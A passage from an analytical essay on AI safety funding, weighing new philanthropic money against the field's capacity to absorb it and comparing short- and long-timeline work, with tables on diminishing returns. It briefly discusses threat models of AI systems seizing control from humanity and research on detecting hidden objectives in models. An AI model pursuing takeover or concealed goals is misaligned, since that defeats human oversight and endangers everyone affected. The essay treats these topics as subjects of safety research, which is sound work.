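All of these values depend on the share price. A $1 change in that price changes the combined value of the fund, the staff pledges and the match by about $1.6 billion, more than Coefficient's expected AI safety commitments for 2026.

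The OpenAI Foundation's wealth doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, because it already owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's valuation in spring 2026. It planned to give about $1 billion that year across all its causes, less than half a percent of the stake.

Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives a similar figure of $40 billion and ties it to two AI companies going public. Ransohoff's estimate covers giving to all causes. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.9 billion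 a year, slightly more than doubling the total in the first table. If the list of opportunities stayed the same, doubling the funding would lower the marginal return by 38% at the central exponent.

### Can the field absorb it?

Coefficient's strategy is to spend early so that the field is bigger when the new donors arrive. It thinks money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire people and make plans. If Coefficient gives Redwood enough to double its staff now, Redwood may be able to use another $50 million well from a donor in 2028. Today's grants are partly meant to improve the returns on later funding, so their value depends on that funding arriving.

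Others doubt that the money will arrive quickly. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically. The historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he thought AI donors might feel more urgency. Adam Nash, whose company provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic staff, expects these younger donors to give faster than earlier generations did. He has a commercial interest in their giving, but he also sees how they use their accounts.

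Funding may also grow faster than donors' ability to judge projects well. Donors without time to investigate tend to copy each other and favour polished proposals from familiar organisations. Founders may spend much of their week talking to donors. Donors could help by making small, fast grants to untested people, giving specialists their own budgets, and paying large grants in stages as projects show they can use the money. Berger is less enthusiastic about large-scale delegation. Coefficient delegates when there is a distinctive case for it, but he doubts that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's saves much.

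If restrictions mean that most new money can pay only for research, the marginal return on research funding could fall a long way while advocacy groups still turn away good staff for lack of funds. Anthropic won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and Good Ventures, as a private foundation, faces tight legal limits on both. Some people in the field also expect donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic to prefer technical research to campaigns against AI companies. Policy work still has some wealthy support, since Anthropic separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards.

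The prospect reminds some people in the field of FTX. Anthropic is a far larger business and its shares now trade publicly, so a sudden disappearance is much less likely. Its share price still ranged from $87.64 to $111.50 in the first three days of trading. An organisation that triples its staff in 2026 because it expects money from Anthropic donors in 2027 will be in trouble if they pay two years late, even if they all eventually keep their promises.

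## Whether short-timeline or long-timeline work exhausts funding faster

Money that reaches charities in 2029 could do a lot of good if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035, but very little if that happens in 2027. A large funder therefore has to decide how much to spend on **short-timeline work**, which helps mainly if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and how much on **long-timeline work**, which helps mainly if it takes a decade or more. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it is better to spend faster when AI is likely to arrive early. But the model uses the same exponent for diminishing returns on all research, so it can't be used to compare how soon each kind of work runs out of good projects.

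### The first dollar and the ones after it

Suppose a funder scores eight projects that cost $1 million each, adjusting for how likely each scenario is. The short-timeline projects are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, and the long-timeline ones 7, 6, 5 and 4. With $1 million, the funder should choose the project worth 10. With $4 million and only one list to fund, it does better with the long-timeline projects, which total 22 points rather than 20. Funding the best two projects from each list gives 29.

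Much of the case for short-timeline work concerns the value of the first project funded. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a project finishes too late. A commenter on the essay gave three more reasons to focus on short timelines: less will have changed, so plans are easier to target; riskier worlds offer more chances to make a difference; and people may think more clearly about problems that are close at hand.

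If these points are right, the best short-timeline project is worth more than the best long-timeline one. Whether the second short-timeline project is worth 9 or 3 still depends on how quickly money can turn into staff, organisations and experiments.

### MacAskill and Taylor's argument

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes the most detailed case for treating money and people differently. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

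In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first. The world is much like today's, and the US government has made no major investment in safety research. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but probably can't spend most of the money effectively in time. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI, and a Chinese developer has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had 20 more years to learn and save, but may lack great opportunities because the field is crowded or the important decisions happen in China.

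MacAskill and Taylor set aside how likely each date is and consider how much good someone could do if it were correct. For work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, they multiply how much the work reduces the chance of takeover by how good the future would be without one. They include the second factor because preventing a takeover achieves less if people then end up under a dictatorship.

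They estimate the second number by multiplying four probabilities. In the table, Taylor's guess comes first and MacAskill's second. Each probability assumes success in the rows above it, and the last row is the product.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
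| Leaving power with people whose values are good enough | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The future looks best in the 2035 scenario, by about 30% over 2027 for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill. A sudden takeoff makes a small group more likely to seize power in 2027, and authoritarian governments have more influence by 2045. (Their note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, but the listed probabilities multiply to 0.16. This reduces Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

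Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today could plausibly do this. There is more risk to remove on short timelines, and fewer other people are working on it.

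They reach the opposite conclusion for funders. Short timelines leave little time to start projects or train researchers, so a shortage of talent would limit the field, and it "seems difficult" to find projects that could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. Longer timelines allow time to build organisations, and perhaps include a period when funders can hire AI researchers. They conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if automation is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best at the short end of that range and funding at the long end. They tentatively favour timelines of more than 10 years for work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover.

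The advice to funders depends more on the claim about tens of billions than on the table's numbers. The note supports that claim with a brief argument and no calculation. MacAskill and Taylor call the note rough and say that on a different day they could easily have concluded that the future is most valuable on short timelines.

The commenter on *Broad Timelines* who favoured focusing on short timelines disagrees with part of this. The counterargument they found most sympathetic was that much of the work should go towards a better future in other ways, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. They were very uncertain but didn't accept either claim. However, their advice was about where people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus, so someone can accept it and still agree with MacAskill and Taylor about money.

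### One year against nine

A simple calculation shows why time matters so much for a large fund. Suppose AI safety can absorb $1 billion of funding in 2027, close to what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, and that this capacity then grows at a steady rate. The table gives the total capacity from 2027 to the end of each scenario.

| Growth in capacity per year | 2027 only | 2027–2035 | 2027–2045 |
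|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1bn | $9bn | $19bn |
| 10% | $1bn | $14bn | $51bn |
| 20% | $1bn | $21bn | $155bn |
| 25% | $1bn | $26bn | $274bn |

At 20% growth, the field can absorb about 21 times as much over nine years as over one. Even with no growth, it can absorb nine times as much. MacAskill and Taylor give the 10–25% range for the past growth of the effective altruism community, and the 21–25% estimates for AI safety staff fall within it. The 2045 column is much less believable, since hardly any field grows by 20% a year for two decades.

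On short timelines, a funder with $10 billion to spend before AI research becomes automated would have to spend ten times the field's capacity in a single year. On the 2035 timeline, with 20% growth, it could spread the same money over $21 billion of capacity, and its last dollar would still be worth well more than the bar. The next table shows the value of that last dollar as a multiple of the bar, assuming the funder divides the money between years as well as possible.

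| Returns curve | All in 2027 | Over 2027–2035 | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| η = 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Logarithmic | 0.10 | 2.1 | 21 |

At the central exponent, every short-timeline project would have to be about eight times as valuable as its long-timeline equivalent for the last dollar spent on each kind of work to do equal good. Neglect of short-timeline work might justify a factor of two or three, but a factor of eight seems unlikely. Small donors don't face this problem.

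Staff time makes the one-year plan look even harder. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job notice, says each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, although many move over $50 million in their first year. If each grantmaker moved $30 million a year, Muehlhauser's figure, spending $10 billion in a year would take more than 300 of them. One commenter guessed that the whole field had about 50. A funder could avoid needing that many only by making very large grants.

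The calculation uses the same bar for both scenarios, which is unfair to short timelines. A funder that knew AI research would be automated within a year would have much less reason to save, and should accept projects it would normally reject. With an exponent of 0.3, a funder that lowers its bar to a fifth of the usual level can spend the whole $10 billion in 2027. The last projects would do a fifth of the usual good, but that may still be better than leaving the money unspent.

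Real funders don't know when AI research will be automated, and money may still be useful afterward, so they shouldn't lower the bar that far. The power law also probably overstates the returns to spending here, because it ignores the disruption that sudden growth causes.

### The same money each year

The comparison also has the funder spending $10 billion a year on short timelines and only about $1.1 billion a year on long ones, so part of the apparently faster exhaustion on short timelines comes from faster spending.

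If the field instead spends $1 billion a year in both scenarios, the difference in 2027 disappears, because the same organisations are hiring from the same pool of people and nobody yet knows which scenario is true. A difference appears only later, and its direction depends on whether budgets grow faster than capacity. The table assumes capacity grows 20% a year and uses an exponent of 0.3.

| Budget growth per year | Budget in 2035 | Marginal return in 2035 compared with 2027 |
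|---|---|---|
| None | $1bn | 2.8 times |
| 20% | $4.3bn | The same |
| 40% | $14.8bn | 0.42 times |

The case in the last row is possible. Coefficient's AI safety commitments are on course to grow sixfold in two years, far faster than 40% a year, and most of the money from the Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes has yet to arrive. Money has also grown faster than membership in the effective altruism community. Its membership grew by an estimated 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, while its committed money, leaving out FTX, grew by about 24% a year. If money keeps growing faster than people, a donor in 2035 will be competing with more money per researcher than a donor does today.

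Governments and companies could add to the crowding. MacAskill and Taylor accept that longer timelines give governments and companies more time to notice the risk of takeover and pay for work against it, so there may be fewer great opportunities left for philanthropists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other funders have raised spending tenfold by 2035, without any growth in the list of projects, and a 50% chance that they have done nothing. With an exponent of 0.3, the marginal return falls to 20% of its present value in the first case and stays at 100% in the second. The average is 60%, and most of the expected value of saving for long timelines comes from the case where other funders do nothing. A funder who first averaged the two budgets, and then calculated the return for a field 5.5 times its present size, would get only 30%.

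Growing this capacity also takes money, because somebody has to train mentors, found organisations and persuade senior people to move into the field. If capacity grows by 10% a year instead of 20%, the total for 2027 to 2035 is $7 billion lower. So a funder who wants to spend billions in the early 2030s has to pay for long-timeline work now.

That work may be able to absorb only modest sums each year. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, because someone has to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for it to reach readers. A second grant for the same book would barely shorten any of these steps. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded and whose members pledge part of their income to charity, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Ten times as much money in its first year probably wouldn't have produced those members by its third year. Similarly,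 the doubled training budget in the earlier example bought no extra trainees for three years.

If timelines are long, AI safety can absorb much more money in total, but much of the work aimed at long timelines can absorb less in any one year.

### Five kinds of work

The input a project is short of is a better guide to how fast its returns diminish than the timeline it is aimed at. The payoff times in this table are rough judgements. The last column mixes grants with head counts because no single measure covers all five kinds of work.

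| Work | When it mainly pays off | What limits it | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices at AI companies | Months to about two years | People the companies will listen to | No good public figures |
| Empirical alignment research | Months to a few years | Experienced research leads, then computing | Coefficient's technical grants: $46m in 2024, $157m in 2025 |
| Alignment theory | Often ten years or more | A small number of suitable people, and steps that must happen in order | No good public figures |
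| Training researchers | Three years or more | Mentors | MATS: 31 fellows in summer 2022, about 120 in summer 2026 |
| Legislation | One legislative session to many years | Experienced policy staff, allies, and legal limits on lobbying money | Coefficient Giving's governance grants: over $140m in 2025, no matching earlier figure |

Of the five, safety practices inside companies probably have the most steeply diminishing returns to funding. Only a few companies matter on a 2027 timeline, and each has only a few people who can change how it trains and releases models. A good proposal that reaches one of those people could be extremely valuable and cost little. After that, more money can pay for detailed plans and outside tests, but it can't create another leading company to influence. MacAskill and Taylor expect the safety community's influence over AI projects to shrink with time, as governments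 take more control or the lead passes to China.

Empirical alignment research is also useful on short timelines, but its returns seem to fall much more slowly as funding grows. Coefficient's technical safety team noticed little loss of value when it tripled its giving, though better AI models had helped by raising the returns. A funder with a 2027 timeline can pay for more experiments right away, as long as experienced people have time for them.

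Theory is nearly the opposite case. Much of it may be serial, in Cook and Corlouer's sense, so 50 new theorists could all end up waiting for the same result. Theory could absorb more funding if researchers pursued many independent approaches, and Coefficient's $10 million for Tsimerman's institute is partly an attempt to find people who can pursue them. Ten years of steady funding for theory may be worth far more than the same sum spent in one year.

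Training can absorb a small amount of funding quickly. MATS, for example, could have spent $2.6 million on its waiting list in summer 2026. Training could absorb much more, but only once more mentors are available.

Some legislative work suits short timelines and some suits long ones. A campaign for a bill nearing a vote can spend money on advertising and organising within weeks. A politician who starts in a state legislature may need a decade to reach an office with power over AI policy, so MacAskill and Taylor recommend supporting candidates for junior offices mainly on 2035 or 2045 timelines. They make a similar recommendation about building a safety field in China.

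Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought that the field spends too much on alignment and too little on slowing AI down. The shorter the timeline, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. The commenter had also found almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI arrives soon. If advocacy for a slowdown is as neglected as this suggests, it could be an important use of short-timeline funding, alongside research. But it would need many political staff, whom policy groups already find hard to hire.

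### Buying AI researchers

All of these limits could loosen if funders could hire AI systems instead of people. MacAskill and Taylor point out that once an AI can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without searching for candidates. They think this mainly helps on longer timelines, because progress after AI research is automated is likely to be slower in that case. Funders might have years to pay for AI researchers that are about as capable as humans and still under control.

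But if automation is coming by the end of 2027, the AI systems on sale early that year must already be close to doing the whole job. On a 2035 timeline, the systems on sale in 2027 would probably be less useful. Short timelines therefore give the field a brief period of unusually good AI labour when it badly needs a way to spend money quickly.

AI systems were already completing long tasks in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, another 2026 job notice, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a "time horizon" of at least 16 hours. This means it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. A model that can finish two days' work unaided is useful, particularly if a hundred more copies can be started in minutes. The figure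 doesn't measure how many copies one researcher can direct before the quality of the research suffers.

According to the 2025 headcount, about 600 people do technical safety research. Spending $10 billion on AI labour in a year would require each of them to direct nearly $17 million worth, about 40 times the $400,000 salary in the earlier example. If each could manage $1 million worth, the total would be $600 million. That would raise the field's assumed capacity of $1 billion by about 60%, but the result would be far less than "tens of billions".

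Funders may also be unable to buy automated research labour when it matters most. Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) disagreed about this. One expected that companies with automated research would keep most of their computing power for their own projects, leaving outsiders too little to compete. Another thought outsiders would be fine, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Facebook all have plenty of computing power and outsiders need only one of them to keep selling access.

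A third participant could imagine every company no longer selling its newest models to the public, leaving outsiders with only older ones. Once a model could help with serious hacking or run a competing business, selling it publicly might cost a company more than it earned. A 90-day lag is tolerable today but could mean a huge gap in ability if progress sped up. The participant suggested that a group close to the safety community should arrange early access with a company and share it with trusted researchers. Such an agreement might increase the field's capacity to use funding well more than another billion dollars would.

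The essay itself makes an unusual argument for funding theory even if AI is very close. Its author accepts that humans may need decades to finish some lines of research. But AIs could take over the unfinished work, and they will need to know which problems are worth pursuing. Humans can use a half-developed theory to direct them, and so rely less on the AIs' own judgement.

If this is right, some theory belongs on the short-timeline list too. A critic in the comments thought short timelines still made such research about a tenth as useful, mainly because the same researchers could be testing current models or working on policy. The critic also worried that a mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. Others doubted that anyone should trust AI systems with this work. Even supporters thought researchers would have to make their work more convincing to AI companies,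 or learn to supervise AI agents themselves. At a tenth of its usual value, theory would fall below most funders' bars, though the best of it might still get funded.

### Coefficient's short-timelines team

In 2025 Coefficient set up a team under Claire Zabel to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Besides making grants, the team looks for founders, does research, brings experts together and considers investing in companies. It aims to ensure that if money can improve the outcome on short timelines, someone spends it.

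The team's work includes looking for what Coefficient Giving calls "super scalable spending opportunities", projects that could use billions of dollars effectively and might appear within a couple of years. The notice mentions projects on the scale of tens of billions, the amount MacAskill and Taylor thought couldn't be absorbed under short timelines. Possible topics include how nonprofits could secure computing power before or during an explosion in AI progress, and how to prepare public institutions. Coefficient says it doesn't have the staff to explore many of the most plausible ideas. So the field's largest funder is still looking for projects of this size, which supports MacAskill and Taylor's view for now, but it hasn't looked very thoroughly.

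According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, shorter timelines have also led Coefficient's AI teams to put more effort into recruiting founders, even though the organisations those founders start may take years to grow.

Nobody seems to have published a dataset that sorts AI safety grants by the timeline they are aimed at. Coefficient Giving may not have had a clear figure even for its own work. *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, from late 2025, gives a memo on how much of the division's work was betting on short timelines as an example task for a new chief of staff. Ord suspects that the field already does more than hedge against early AI and may be actively betting on it, but he says he can't be sure without knowing the full range of work. Until someone classifies the grants, nobody can check whether short-timeline spending is further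 along its returns curve than long-timeline spending.

Grants would be hard to classify as short-timeline or long-timeline work because many are both. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams organise their work by subject and hedge across timelines, and Coefficient thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

### Work that pays off either way

The commenter who favoured short timelines expected most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI came later, but expected work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI came sooner. Empirical research fits this pattern. A method for detecting hidden objectives in a model would help in 2027, and the people who developed it could train others if AI took until 2035. By contrast, a doctorate that begins in 2027 would be worth very little if AI research were automated that December.

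Despite this overlap, the choice of which work to fund can still depend on timelines. Suppose an empirical project is worth 8 points if AI arrives within five years and 5 if it arrives later, while a scheme that pays for doctorates is worth 0 and 9. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, which gives the empirical project an expected value of 5.6 points and the doctorates 7.2. The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at about 50%, which gives the empirical project 6.5 and the doctorates 4.5. The two forecasts are for slightly different events, but their probabilities differ enough to reverse the ranking.

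Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. He also warns that short-timeline work can lose value in ways that are easy to miss. A plan built around today's companies and politicians may be useless by 2035, and people may stop listening to a community that has loudly predicted AI by 2028.

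A funder can also delay some long-timeline work, but it can't go back and spend more on preparing for AI in 2027. Imagine a field that spends $1 billion a year and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If AI hasn't arrived after 10 years, all the spending in the second decade will go to the 20-year scenario. To give both scenarios the same total, the field would have to spend its whole first-decade budget on the 10-year scenario. It would end up funding many short-timeline projects that were worse than the best long-timeline ones. It would also neglect the training and theory that can't wait until the second decade, so equal totals are a poor target.

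The overlap also reduces the total amount the field can absorb. If a funder finds $1 billion of good experiments that would help on either timeline, it can't count that money twice, as both short-timeline and long-timeline capacity. Funding those experiments uses up opportunities on both timelines. The remaining projects are more specialised, such as emergency plans for a single company on short timelines and doctorates on long ones, and to choose between them the funder has to judge how likely each timeline is.
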